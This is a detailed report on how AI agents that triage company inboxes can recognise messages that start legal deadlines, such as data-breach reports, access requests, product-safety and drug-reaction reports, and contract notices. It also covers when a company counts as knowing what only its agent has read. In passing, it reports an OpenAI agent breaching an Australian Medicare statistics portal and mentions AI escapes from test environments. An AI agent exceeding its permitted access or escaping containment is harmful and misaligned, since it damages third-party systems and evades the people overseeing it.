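# AI agents and legal, contractual and safety deadlines started by incoming messages

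## Deadlines that start when a message arrives

Many legal, contractual and safety duties begin when a particular fact or document reaches an organisation, and fall due a set time later. For example, a company may have 72 hours to tell a regulator about a data breach after learning of it, and has a month to answer a request for a copy of someone's personal data. The fact or document that starts such a deadline is a *trigger*, and the period from the trigger to the due date is a *clock*. Most triggers arrive in ordinary correspondence, and the sender often doesn't know they have started a deadline.

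Organisations have traditionally relied on people to notice messages that start deadlines. Some now have an *agent* read incoming messages first. An agent is an AI system, usually one that runs on a language model, that reads messages and acts through tools such as email, ticketing and calendars. (Lawyers also use "agent" for a person or firm that acts on another's behalf, which this report calls a "legal agent".) A company can safely leave an inbox to an agent only if the agent can recognise a message that starts a deadline, work out the due date and keep track of the duty until somebody has met it.

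### One day's inbox

A hypothetical company makes chargers and other small electronics, runs its own online shop, and sells in the European Union and the United States. On Friday 4 December 2026, its agent reads five messages among hundreds of others.

- A customer asks for a refund on a charger. After the order number and a grumble about delivery, the customer mentions that the charger burned a table.
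- A supplier that holds a copy of the shop's customer database writes that it has noticed "unusual access" to the shared data and is looking into it.
- A former customer sends one line: "what do you have on me?"
- A short email carries a court order as an attachment. The order directs the company to hand over sales records and refers to the court's rules for the timing.
- The vendor of the company's warehouse software gives notice, under a numbered clause of the contract, of a higher price. The contract allows the company 30 days from receipt to object, but the vendor does not mention that.

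None of the five messages contains a deadline, so an agent that searched for dates, or for words like "urgent" and "due by", would find nothing. The time limits are in statutes, court rules and a contract signed years ago. Tone is not much of a guide either, since the supplier is reassuring, the vendor's message is routine, and the customer with the burned table mostly wants a refund.

### The parts of a duty

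If the supplier's message is true and an intruder did get into the customer data, the company must report the breach under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That duty has seven parts.

A personal data breach starts the deadline, and the definition of a breach is broad. The UK's version of the law has the same rule. Writing about that version, the law firm Hogan Lovells lists phishing, stolen credentials and unauthorised access to a system among the events that may need urgent assessment. Breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk are exempt.

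The *start event* is the event from which the period runs. Here it is the company becoming aware of the breach, which may be a week after the intrusion. The supplier's email may or may not be enough to make the company aware, since the "unusual access" it reports could be an engineer on holiday logging in from a hotel. How much a company must know before it counts as aware is a separate legal question.

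The company must report "without undue delay" and, "where feasible", within 72 hours. The 72 hours are therefore an outer limit, and a company that has everything it needs on the first morning can't wait until the third to report. A counting rule determines how weekends, holidays and time zones affect the deadline, which matters a good deal when a message arrives on a Friday.

The company must notify the data protection authority. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the company must also tell those people without undue delay, so one message can start several deadlines. The duty to tell the people affected is best treated separately, because it has a different threshold and recipient and no set number of hours.

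The notification must say what happened, roughly how many people and records were affected, what the likely consequences are, what the company is doing about it, and whom to contact. Companies seldom have all of this in three days. Dan Whitehead, a partner at Hogan Lovells who advises on such incidents, reports that in major attacks some of the core facts stay unclear for days, weeks and sometimes months. He recommends updating the authorities as the investigation continues, and Article 33 allows companies to supply the information in phases.

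The duty ends with the report and any promised follow-up, or with a recorded, defensible conclusion that the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Sending the supplier a thank-you reply or moving the ticket to another team doesn't end it.

Each of these parts can differ in a related law. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers breaches at a "business associate", a contractor that handles patient data for a hospital or insurer. *Notification by a business associate* (2009), published in eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations, requires the contractor to give notice without unreasonable delay and at most 60 calendar days after discovering a breach. A breach counts as discovered on the day reasonable diligence would have revealed it, so the deadline can start before anyone knows about the breach. The notice goes to the hospital or insurer, not a regulator. It must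 identify, as far as possible, every person whose data was exposed and include whatever else the hospital or insurer needs for its own notices to patients.

That last item shows that these duties come in chains. The contractor's notice discharges one duty and may start another when it reaches the hospital's inbox. The charger company is in the same position with its supplier.

### Receipt, awareness and decision clocks

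The start event is the part, of the seven, that a reader of messages is most likely to get wrong. There are three kinds of start event.

A *receipt clock* starts when an item arrives, whether or not anyone has read it. The former customer's question starts one because the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, and the one-month deadline for responding runs from receipt. A request needs no special form or legal vocabulary, so "what do you have on me?" can be enough. The vendor's notice also starts a receipt clock, because the contract counts its 30 days from receipt. The court order does too if the court's rules allow it to be served as an emailed attachment.

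An *awareness clock* starts when the organisation knows a fact, or when the law treats it as knowing. The supplier's message and the customer's report of a burned table both involve one. US law requires manufacturers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. One burned table may not support that conclusion, but it might be the fourth such complaint this quarter, and the customer has no way of knowing that.

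A *decision clock* starts when the organisation reaches a conclusion. The standard example is a 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule that gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. None of the five messages starts a decision clock on arrival, but the supplier's might lead to one later if the charger company is listed on an American exchange and its management concludes that the breach is material. The rule also forbids unreasonable delay in making that determination, which limits the company's control over when the clock starts.

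A single duty can combine two kinds of clock, as in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. In the consolidated text of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must report immediately after it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. That is a decision clock with a period of roughly zero. There is also an awareness clock of 15 days, which expires even if the provider hasn't decided whether there is a link. An agent that recorded only one of these clocks would get the deadline badly wrong in some cases.

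### Ten duties and their periods

The table lists ten duties of this kind. Some would never apply to the charger company, but together they show most of the ways such duties vary.

| Duty | Type of clock | Period | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33, personal data breach | Awareness | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours | Data protection authority |
| GDPR subject access request | Receipt | One month; up to two more if requests are complex or numerous | The person who asked |
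| HIPAA, breach notice by a business associate | Awareness | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 calendar days | The hospital, insurer or other covered entity |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability under active attack or a severe security incident in a digital product | Awareness | Early warning in 24 hours and fuller notice in 72; final report 14 days after a fix exists (vulnerability) or one month after the fuller notice (incident) | National cyber incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
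| EU AI Act Article 73, serious incident | Awareness, with a decision clock inside it | Immediately once a causal link is established or reasonably likely; at most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority; for some systems, the EU's AI Office |
| California SB 53, critical safety incident at a frontier AI developer | Awareness | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | California Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate public authority |
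| US consumer product hazard | Awareness, often after a short inquiry | 24 hours from obtaining reportable information; normally up to 10 working days to investigate if that is unclear | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
| US medical device report by a manufacturer | Awareness | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if urgent remedial action is needed | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| US report of a serious and unexpected adverse drug reaction | Receipt | 15 calendar days | FDA |
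| Notice under a contract | Usually receipt | Whatever the contract provides | The other party, at the address the contract names |

Two adjacent rows in the table show how little an agent can infer by analogy. A device maker and a drug company may each receive an email about a patient who fell ill, and both report to the FDA. The device maker has 30 days from becoming aware of a reportable event, while the drug company has 15 days from first receiving the information. A model that applies one company's rule to the other will get both the start event and the period wrong.

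*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) is the source for the SB 53 deadlines. It also points out that the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and that no AI system's escape from its test environment has clearly met the definition so far. A short deadline is no burden if the event that triggers it almost never occurs. The entries for the Cyber Resilience Act, consumer products, devices and drugs, and for SB 53's recipients, follow the rules as they stood in 2025, so a company should check them against the current text before relying on them.

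### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several of these rules. Only the half on AI has become law.

Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) traces that half from political agreement in May 2026 to publication on 24 July. That half did not change the periods in Article 73, which are still 15, 10 and 2 days in Osborne Clarke's text, but it did change who receives some companies' reports. Where one provider, or one corporate group, develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system that uses it, the provider now generally reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

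It is unclear whether Article 73 already applies. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing while the deal was still provisional, listed incident reporting among the requirements for high-risk systems and described the plan to delay the high-risk rules until December 2027 and August 2028. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert says Article 73 became applicable on 2 August 2026. The adopted text supports that date, because it postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that until December 2027 nobody has the status that triggers the reporting duty. The Commission's final guidance on Article 73 might have settled this, but it had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote. A provider whose product plainly fits one of the high-risk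 categories would be rash to rely heavily on this argument, since an unnecessary report does little harm.

The data half would change the GDPR, but the current deadlines still apply. The Commission wants to extend the 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and raise the threshold for reporting, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Companies would report only breaches likely to result in a high risk, whereas today they must report unless a risk is unlikely, Mondaq's *Digital omnibus package* explains. The member states have agreed a negotiating position on the package, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, described the talks with the Parliament as still to come. On 17 November, Turki (2026), in *Digitaler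 Omnibus*, still described the changes as planned.

This matters more for an agent than for a privacy lawyer who has followed the legislation. A language model may well have been trained on a year of articles about the 96-hour rule, many with headlines that read as if it were settled. If it answers from memory, it could give the charger company a day more than the law allows and miss a moderate-risk breach that the company must report. New time limits are also coming soon. Fischer and Presta note that laws in New York and Illinois will impose a 72-hour limit on reports by AI developers from the beginning of 2027, so a list of periods that was complete in December 2026 will be out of date in January.

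### What an agent changes

People also miss messages that start deadlines. There is little direct evidence so far on how often agents do, so the main argument for treating agents as a separate problem is based on how they fit into the work.

In a shop with human staff, the clerk who reads the refund request, the colleague who opens the returned parcel or the supervisor who reviews a sample of tickets might notice the burned table. Any of them could say that it sounds bad and ask someone about it, even without having heard of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. An agent can read the request, check the order, issue the refund, send a courteous reply and close the ticket within a minute, without anyone at the company seeing the sentence about the table. The agent would still do well on the measures that shops usually apply to customer service, such as time to resolution and customer satisfaction.

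The agent can also mishandle the other four messages without anyone noticing. It might ask the supplier for details and mark the ticket as waiting, while the 72 hours may already be running. It might send the former customer only an order history, which falls well short of what the GDPR requires, and a partly answered request is harder to find later than an untouched one. If it reads only the body of emails, it might file the court order under general correspondence. If it thanks the vendor and confirms that the company has noted the new price, it has supplied proof of the date of receipt and missed the chance to object.

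Shared inboxes are an obvious place to install an agent, and they receive serious notices because senders use whatever address they can find, regardless of a message's legal consequences. Fischer and Presta recount that after one of OpenAI's own agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month and then told the government by emailing a general public inbox.

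An agent can open every attachment at any hour, read each email to the end, and compare it with a list of triggers that no clerk would remember. This helps only if the company has given the agent that list and a person to hand the matter to. Otherwise, the company is relying on an agent that has the authority to end the conversation but no instruction to check whether a message creates a duty.

What the company knows also becomes uncertain. When the deadlines for the burned table and the unusual access started may depend on whether the law treats a company as aware of something that only its software has read. The deadlines for the former customer's question, the vendor's notice and, if the emailed service is valid, the court order started on Friday, when the messages arrived, whether or not a person had read them.

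## When an organisation counts as having received or known something

To find out whether the vendor's 30 days are running, the company only has to check when the price notice arrived. The supplier's email about unusual access is harder to assess, because that deadline starts when the company is aware of a breach, and a company has no mind of its own. The law therefore treats certain people's knowledge as the company's, and treats the company as knowing what it should have found out. Legislators and regulators wrote nearly all of these rules for human readers, so it helps to understand how they apply to people before considering agents that read the inbox.

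### Receipt without a reader

For commercial messages in the United States, the usual rule on receipt is section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. A message is received when it enters a system that the recipient has designated or uses for messages of that kind, provided that the recipient can retrieve it and the system can process its format. This applies "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". The drafters compared this to a mailed notice that the recipient never reads.

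So the vendor's clock probably started on Friday, but the parties can agree on a different rule. Many contracts name an address for formal notices, and a notice that went to the customer service inbox instead may not count. UETA also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from how they behave. If the agent sends an automatic acknowledgement, the vendor can use it to prove that something arrived, but not what the message contained.

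The position in the EU is similar for requests like the former customer's. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of national privacy regulators, considers in its guidelines on the right of access that the month starts when a request reaches the company through one of its official channels, even if nobody is aware of it. A company that has provided a suitable channel can ignore a request sent to a random address or to a channel plainly not meant for such requests. It would be hard to argue that a shop's main customer inbox is either of these.

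The court order is the least predictable of the five messages, because whether an email counts as service depends on the court's rules. Outside their e-filing systems, US federal courts generally allow documents in a case to be served by email only on someone who has consented in writing. An agent can't tell from the attachment whether the company consented.

Deadlines for reporting adverse drug reactions also run from receipt, but some of the rules refer to people receiving the information. Under the international and European guidelines, day zero is the day on which any of the company's personnel first receives the four elements required for a valid report. The European guideline counts sales representatives and contractors as personnel. The deadline starts even if nobody recognises the message as an adverse reaction report and it hasn't reached the safety department. The European guideline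 also requires companies to check the websites and social media they run often enough to meet deadlines counted from the day a member of the public posted the information, even if nobody at the company read it that day.

### How much a company must know, and who must know it

The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) are the main official account of when a company becomes aware of a data breach. Under them, a company is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The guidelines repeat guidance from 2018, including this test, almost unchanged.

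Its examples show what counts as certainty. If a stranger writes to say they have received a customer's data by mistake, and encloses proof, the company is aware. If a criminal demands a ransom, the company is aware once it has checked its systems and confirmed the attack. A company that loses an unencrypted USB stick is aware when it realises the stick is gone, even though it may never learn whether anyone read the files.

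The charger company's supplier is a "processor", which handles personal data on another company's behalf. Before reporting a breach, a processor has to establish that it happened but doesn't have to judge how dangerous it is. The company it works for is in principle aware of the breach as soon as the processor reports it. The supplier's email reports only unusual access and an ongoing inquiry, so the charger company is probably not yet aware on Friday evening. It may investigate briefly, but it has to act on the alert. The EDPB warns that if the company ignores the email and a breach turns out to have occurred, the regulator could treat this as a failure to notify.

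American safety regulators ask for less certainty. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a device maker becomes aware of a reportable event when an employee has information that "reasonably suggests" one. Under the Code's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2018), a firm shouldn't wait to report until it is sure that a consumer product has a hazardous defect. The first complaint can be enough, and the firm may deny in its report that there is a defect.

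The rules differ more over who has to have the information. The clock for a device maker's ordinary 30-day report starts when any employee has it, so a receptionist who hears about an injury can start the clock before the unit that handles complaints has heard anything. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) advises manufacturers to have all employees forward complaints promptly to a designated unit. Unless the FDA has asked for an urgent five-day report in writing, the clock for that report starts only when the need for urgent action becomes clear to an employee who supervises regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or whose job involves adverse event reports. For hospitals, the information must reach medical personnel, who by definition include any employee responsible for receiving complaints.

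To decide whether a firm has received information, the Consumer Product Safety Commission considers whether it reached an official or employee who can reasonably be expected to appreciate what it means. A packer who sees a returned charger with a brown mark on it might not qualify, but a customer service supervisor very likely would. The Commission ordinarily allows at most five working days for the information to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. It treats the firm as knowing as soon as either of them knows.

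HIPAA's rule is broader. A contractor that handles patient data is treated as having discovered a breach once any employee, officer or other legal agent knows of it. This excludes the person who committed the breach, since otherwise an insider's breach would start the deadline immediately. Whether an outside firm is a legal agent depends on how much control the other party has over its work, and this can move a deadline by weeks. The US health department explained in 2013 that if a hospital's contractor is also its legal agent, the contractor's discovery counts as the hospital's, so the hospital's own 60 days start even if the contractor hasn't yet told it about the breach. If the contractor is independent, the 60 days start when the hospital receives the contractor's notice.

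| Rule | What the organisation must have | Whose knowledge counts | Whether "should have known" is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33 | Reasonable certainty that an incident has compromised personal data | The company's; the rule names no category of person | Yes, in regulators' decisions |
| HIPAA, business associates | Knowledge of the breach | Any employee, officer or other legal agent, except whoever committed the breach | Yes, expressly |
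| US medical devices, ordinary manufacturer's report | Information that reasonably suggests a reportable event | Any employee | Not in the definition |
| US consumer products | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a hazardous defect exists | An official or employee able to appreciate its significance | Yes, expressly |
| Adverse drug reactions | The minimum information for a valid report | Any personnel, including contractors in the EU | Seldom relevant, since the period runs from receipt |

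### Imputed and constructive knowledge

These rules build on an older body of law about people who act for others. A company can learn things only through people, so the law *imputes* what some of them know to the company, meaning it treats their knowledge as the company's own. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) is the standard account of the US law. Deborah DeMott was then the lead drafter of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow.

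In one of her examples, an art collector hires a man to buy land for a museum. Before the sale closes, he learns that a third person has an unrecorded claim on the land, but he doesn't tell the collector. The law still treats her as knowing of the claim, so she takes the land subject to it, even though he broke his duty to her by not telling her.

That is hard on the collector, and DeMott thinks the traditional justifications for imputation are incomplete. Her own is about incentives. If the law counted only what people had reported to the company they act for, the company could benefit when they reported nothing. People who act for others may sense which facts their employer would rather not hear, and outsiders would often find it difficult to prove that such an understanding existed. Imputation removes the need to prove it.

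The final *Restatement*, published in 2006, covers this in three sections. Under section 5.02, a formal notice is effective against the company if it goes to someone with actual or apparent authority to receive it. Under section 5.03, the company has notice of a fact that its legal agent knows or has reason to know if the fact is material to that person's duties, unless the person owes somebody else a duty to keep it secret. Section 5.04 makes an exception where the person was acting against the company, solely for their own or someone else's purposes, but the company still has notice if that is needed to protect an outsider who dealt with it in good faith. This exception probably would not cover a clerk who hides a complaint to save himself an hour of paperwork.

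When deciding whether a company knew a fact, American courts mostly disregard where its representative learned it, while English courts have given this more weight. In an 1884 case that DeMott recounts, a company's secretary learned of a claim on some of its shares when a solicitor read out documents on the day of a relative's funeral. The court held that the company didn't know of the claim, because the secretary hadn't been there on company business. This rarely matters for an inbox, since whoever reads the company's mail is on company business.

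*Constructive knowledge* applies where nobody knew something but somebody had a duty to look, whereas imputation treats a company as knowing what a person acting for it knows. DeMott illustrates the difference with an estate agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a building, knows that they mean termites, and doesn't look further. She has reason to know about the termites, and the law imputes that to the seller. If she had never inspected the building, there would be nothing to impute, and the seller could be liable only if he owed the buyer a duty to inspect and had left it to her.

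HIPAA and the consumer product rules both contain such a duty. HIPAA requires reasonable diligence. Under the consumer product rules, the Commission treats a firm as knowing whatever it would have known if it had taken due care to find out whether complaints were true. In the rules on fines, a "knowing" violation likewise includes one that a reasonable person would have known about.

Under the GDPR, companies must have measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has taken place. The EDPB reads this as an obligation to make sure that they become aware of breaches in good time. That comes close to a "should have known" standard, although Article 33 has no such phrase. Two regulators have since had to decide when a company had become aware of a breach.

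### Twitter and Booking.com

The Twitter case began when someone outside the company reported through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws, that protected accounts could become public. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2020), this happened when a user of the Android app changed their email address. Twitter's Dublin company was responsible for the data in Europe, and the American company, Twitter Inc., was its processor.

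Boyes Turner's *Tweeting tardy* sets out the early dates. The report arrived on 26 December 2018. A contractor assessed it on 29 December and referred it to Twitter Inc. the same day. Twitter Inc. didn't review it until 2 January 2019, and asked its lawyers for guidance on 3 January. The lawyers thought it should go through the company's incident process, but somebody missed a step, and the Dublin company's data protection officer didn't hear about it until 7 January. The Dublin company notified the regulator the next day. Twitter later blamed staffing between Christmas and New Year.

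Twitter argued that the Dublin company became aware on 7 January, which would have put the notification well within 72 hours. The Irish regulator disagreed, holding that the company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest and so should have notified by 6 January. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Twitter Fined €450,000 by the Data Protection Commission for GDPR Violations*, the finding was based on what Twitter "ought" to have done. A company must make sure that its processor has a working procedure for telling it about breaches. If the deadline ran from the day a faulty procedure finally delivered the news, companies with worse procedures would get more time to notify.

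The €450,000 fine also covered poor records of the breach, according to the EDPB's *Irish Data Protection Commission announces decision in Twitter inquiry* (2020). Other European regulators had objected that the amount first proposed was too low. Inside Privacy's *Twitter fine* discusses the decision's reasoning under the label "constructive awareness". That reasoning qualifies the rule that a company is aware of a breach once its processor has informed it. The EDPB had attached the words "in principle" to that rule, and the Irish decision suggests what exceptions they allow.

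In late 2018, criminals phoned hotels in the United Arab Emirates, tricked staff into revealing their passwords, and accessed the booking data of 4,109 people on Booking.com. On 9 January 2019, one hotel emailed its account manager at Booking.com to say that somebody had contacted a guest under false pretences. It emailed again on 13 January about a second guest. The account manager didn't tell the security team until 31 January. That team finished its first investigation on 4 February, and Booking.com reported the breach on 7 February.

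The Dutch regulator chose 13 January. One odd call to a guest might have had another explanation, but calls to two guests of the same hotel from strangers who knew their booking details pointed to a leak. The company's own procedures required staff to report suspected incidents to the security team at once, and the regulator didn't accept an account manager's failure to do so as an excuse. It therefore treated the report as 22 days late and fined Booking.com €475,000. It made the decision in December 2020 and announced it in March 2021.

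Both regulators started the clock on the day by which a properly organised company would have had enough information to be reasonably certain of a breach. In each case, that day came after the first message but before the specialists had finished their work. The Irish regulator did not count the eight days between the bug report and 3 January, and the Dutch regulator did not start the clock at the hotel's first email. For Booking.com, the clock started when an email with enough information reached an employee who looked after hotels and had no particular expertise in data breaches. Many companies would now consider giving that employee's job to an AI agent.

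### A message that only an agent has read

Suppose that the charger company's agent has read about the burned table, sent the refund and closed the ticket, and that no employee has seen the message. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have decided whether the company then knows about the incident for the purposes of a reporting deadline. The Law Commission of England and Wales published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025 that raised the general difficulty of applying legal tests of knowledge and intention where AI is involved, but it proposed no rule. The American texts haven't changed to deal with the question either. In August 2026, the HIPAA rule in the eCFR still listed employees, officers and legal agents and did not mention software.

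The nearest thing to a precedent is a 2020 Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, about software that had sold cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market price. The court had to decide whether the seller knew that the buyers were making a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended from when he wrote the software up to the time of the trades, since the program only did what he had told it to. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. The majority's method is hard to apply to an agent that runs on a language model, because nobody specified in advance how it should interpret a burned table. Lord Mance's test would be easier to apply, and it is close to constructive knowledge.

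There are three main ways to answer the question for deadlines.

One view is that an AI agent is part of the company's systems, like a more elaborate mail server, so a message that reaches the agent has reached the company. The commentary to the *Restatement* supports treating the agent as part of those systems. It classes computer programs as instruments of their users, and under it users bear the consequences even of malfunctions that nobody foresaw.

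This view is right for deadlines that run from receipt. It covers the vendor's notice, the former customer's request and, if emailed service is valid, the court order. It very probably also covers adverse drug reactions in the US, where the period runs from the company's receipt. The European wording about personnel leaves a little more room for argument. But companies there must count deadlines from the date of a post on their own website, so they would struggle to explain why an email in their inbox is different.

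Arrival proves less when a deadline runs from awareness. A letter in a locked mailbox has arrived, but the addressee doesn't know what is in it. The view is most plausible under the GDPR, where the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware, without specifying through whom. The EDPB also expects companies to use software, such as log analysers, to detect irregularities. But it treats an alert as a reason to investigate, and the Irish regulator didn't start the deadline on the day Twitter's bug report came in. If a stranger's email contained clear proof of a leak, a regulator could reasonably find that the company was aware when the email arrived, whoever or whatever opened it. The supplier's vague email wouldn't make the company aware on arrival, even if a person read it.

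**A rule that depends on what employees know leaves a gap when an AI agent handles the message.** The definition for medical devices is the clearest case. If a patient emails a device maker about an injury and an AI agent sends out a replacement, no employee has acquired any information. Imputation doesn't help, because only a legal agent's knowledge can be imputed. DeMott defines a legal agent as a person who consents to act for another, and the *Restatement*'s commentary expressly says that a computer program cannot be one. The same problem arises with HIPAA's list of people and the Commission's "official or employee". Lawyers for a company facing a fine would add that it is up to regulators to change their wording if they want it to cover software.

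One answer is in a neighbouring section of the device rules. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* counts the 30 days from the day the manufacturer "receive[s] or otherwise become[s] aware of" the information. If receiving is separate from becoming aware, arrival is enough, and the definition about employees applies only to becoming aware. But "otherwise" can also suggest that receiving is one way of becoming aware, in which case the definition applies to receiving too. Both readings are reasonable, and the FDA could settle the point with a sentence of guidance.

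The gap is also narrower in practice, because employees usually see some of an agent's work. An employee may approve the refund, or skim a daily summary with a line about a patient's burn. The definition requires only that an employee has acquired the information, not that they recognised it as reportable, so a glance at a dashboard could start the 30 days. The gap existed before AI. The basic definition mentions only employees, but device makers have long used outside contractors to read complaints, and FDA advises them to set out those contractors' roles in their procedures.

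**Constructive knowledge** is the most convincing of the three answers for awareness clocks. Under HIPAA and the consumer product rules, a company is responsible for what a diligent organisation would have found out, so it matters little whether an agent can know anything. Reading one's own mail is about the least that diligence could require. The Irish and Dutch decisions produce the same result under the GDPR. This approach fits what regulators have already done and doesn't depend on any theory about machine minds. It also addresses the incentive that worried DeMott, since a company that could avoid knowing about injuries by having only software read its complaints would have a reason to keep its staff away from them.

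Constructive knowledge is harder to date than arrival, because the clock starts when a diligent company would have known, and people can disagree about when that was. If the agent marked the message as a possible safety problem and nobody opened the queue, a regulator would have an easy case. The case would be harder if the agent noticed nothing and the customer had mentioned the table only in passing. Even then, the company would have to explain why it had put the agent in charge of complaints without telling it to look for injuries, and Booking.com's experience with its account manager suggests that would be difficult. A regulator might also argue that a company whose agent reads every message within a minute should find things out sooner than one with a backlog. The company could reply that it shouldn't be worse off for having bought a faster agent. No decision seems to have tested either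 argument.

However, there would be unusually good evidence of when the agent read the message. In its full report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a firm must give a chronology that begins with the first information that eventually led to the report, along with copies or a summary of the complaints. If the burned table turns out to be the first of a dozen, the chronology starts when the agent read about it on Friday 4 December, and the agent's log will probably record the time to the second.

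For medical devices, the definition of awareness has no "should have known" clause, so a device maker could argue that its 30-day period never started because no employee had read the complaint. But FDA points out that manufacturers also have a separate duty to review and evaluate every complaint about a device. If the agent's reading doesn't count as a review, the company has broken that duty. If it does count, the company will find it awkward to claim that it reviewed the complaint without learning what it said.

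## How an agent recognises that a message starts a deadline

A customer service agent reads each message to find out what the sender wants. If a customer reports a burned table and asks for a refund, an agent with no other instruction issues the refund and closes the ticket. To notice that the damage may start a deadline, the agent also has to compare the facts in every message with a written list of triggers, and store the result even when nothing matches.

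### Why urgency is a poor guide

Urgency is a poor test of whether a message starts a deadline, because it mostly reflects how soon the sender wants an answer, and the law hardly ever makes a deadline depend on that. Asking a language model whether a message is urgent is the easiest check to build, but an inbox sorted this way would put the vendor's price notice near the bottom, even though the company loses its right to object if it does nothing for 30 days. A customer's message in capitals about a late parcel would rank near the top, and a fake invoice might rank higher still, because that kind of fraud relies on time pressure.

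Suppose a patient emails a drug company about a missing leaflet and adds that she has had a rash since Tuesday, without blaming the tablets. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an unprompted report like this counts as a suspected reaction even if the writer doesn't connect it with the drug, so an agent that waited for her to complain about the tablets would miss it.

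"Does this message start a legal deadline?" is a better question, but it requires the model to recall the law, find the facts and apply the law to them in a single step. If the model answers no, nobody can tell from that answer whether it classified the data as non-personal, used an out-of-date rule, or never opened the attachment.

Some evidence supports splitting the question up. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies and found that language models performed more consistently when they extracted particular facts or sorted text into fixed categories than when they reasoned freely about a case. In one of those studies, GPT-4 turned plain-language questions into correct database queries 8.3% of the time, and 78.3% of the time when it was also given a document explaining the business context. Writing queries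 is a different task from reading messages, but the result suggests that a model does much better when it is given the relevant rules.

In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues describe a similar approach at the drug company GSK. A language model answers set questions about published research, such as whether an abstract contains a reportable event. No study appears to have compared set questions with simply asking "is this urgent?" on a company's own incoming mail.

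### The recognition procedure

The written list is called the *trigger register*. Each entry contains a test, the start event, the period, the recipient and the person responsible. Somebody who knows the law writes the test as separate elements, so that a reader can check each one against the facts. When a message satisfies every element, the agent opens an *obligation record*, which stores the evidence, start event, due date, owner and status for that one deadline.

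```
for each item that arrives, on any channel:
    parts = collect(item)       # body, attachments, quoted thread,
                                # quarantined mail
    facts = extract(parts)      # who, what, when, which product or data,
                                # each with the passage it came from
    facts = facts + related_facts_on_file(facts)

    for each entry in trigger_register:
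        for each element in entry.test:
            result[element] = compare(element, facts)
                                # "met", "not met" or "missing"

        if every element is "met":
            open_obligation_record(entry, facts)
        else if the core element is "met" and none is "not met":
            ask_for(missing elements)
            keep_open(entry, facts)
        store(entry, result)
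```

The core element is the event the entry is about, such as an injury, a sign of an intrusion or a request for data. Without a core element, the procedure would be unusable. For example, an order for two chargers doesn't mention a data breach, so most elements of the breach entry would be marked "missing", and the agent would ask the shopper about a breach.

**Collecting** means finding everything that arrived. The court order is in an attachment, and a supplier's "see below" may refer to a security alert three replies down the quoted thread. A spam filter may quarantine the supplier's warning because it mentions suspicious logins and may contain a link. In the US, a quarantined message probably still counts as received. The agent can safely read a plain-text copy of quarantined mail without following any links. If it can't read something, such as a password-protected file or a blurred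 scan, it should record that part as unread, rather than report it as empty, and give it to a person.

The agent extracts a short list of facts from the message: who wrote it, on whose behalf, what happened, to whom, and which product or data was involved. It should record dates in separate fields, because the day of the accident, the day the sender heard about it and the day the message arrived can start different deadlines.

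The agent should record each fact with the exact words it came from. Ordinary software can then check that those words occur in the message, which catches some invented facts. Kim and colleagues found invented details, including drug names, in several kinds of study, and warned that such errors can be plausible enough for a non-specialist to miss. The European Medicines Agency's guideline also expects companies to keep the reporter's own description and avoid inferences. If the customer wrote "burned", the agent should record "burned", not "caught fire" or "left a mark".

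When **comparing**, the agent marks each element "met", "not met" or "missing". "Not met" requires evidence against the element. If the message and the company's files don't settle the point, the result is "missing". In the example of the supplier's email, the contract on file shows that the shared database holds customers' names and addresses, so the element "personal data" is met. The unusual access is a sign of a possible security incident, so the core element is met too. Whether anyone got at the data is missing. An agent that returned "not met" because the supplier hadn't confirmed a breach would have closed the question on Friday evening while it was still unanswered.

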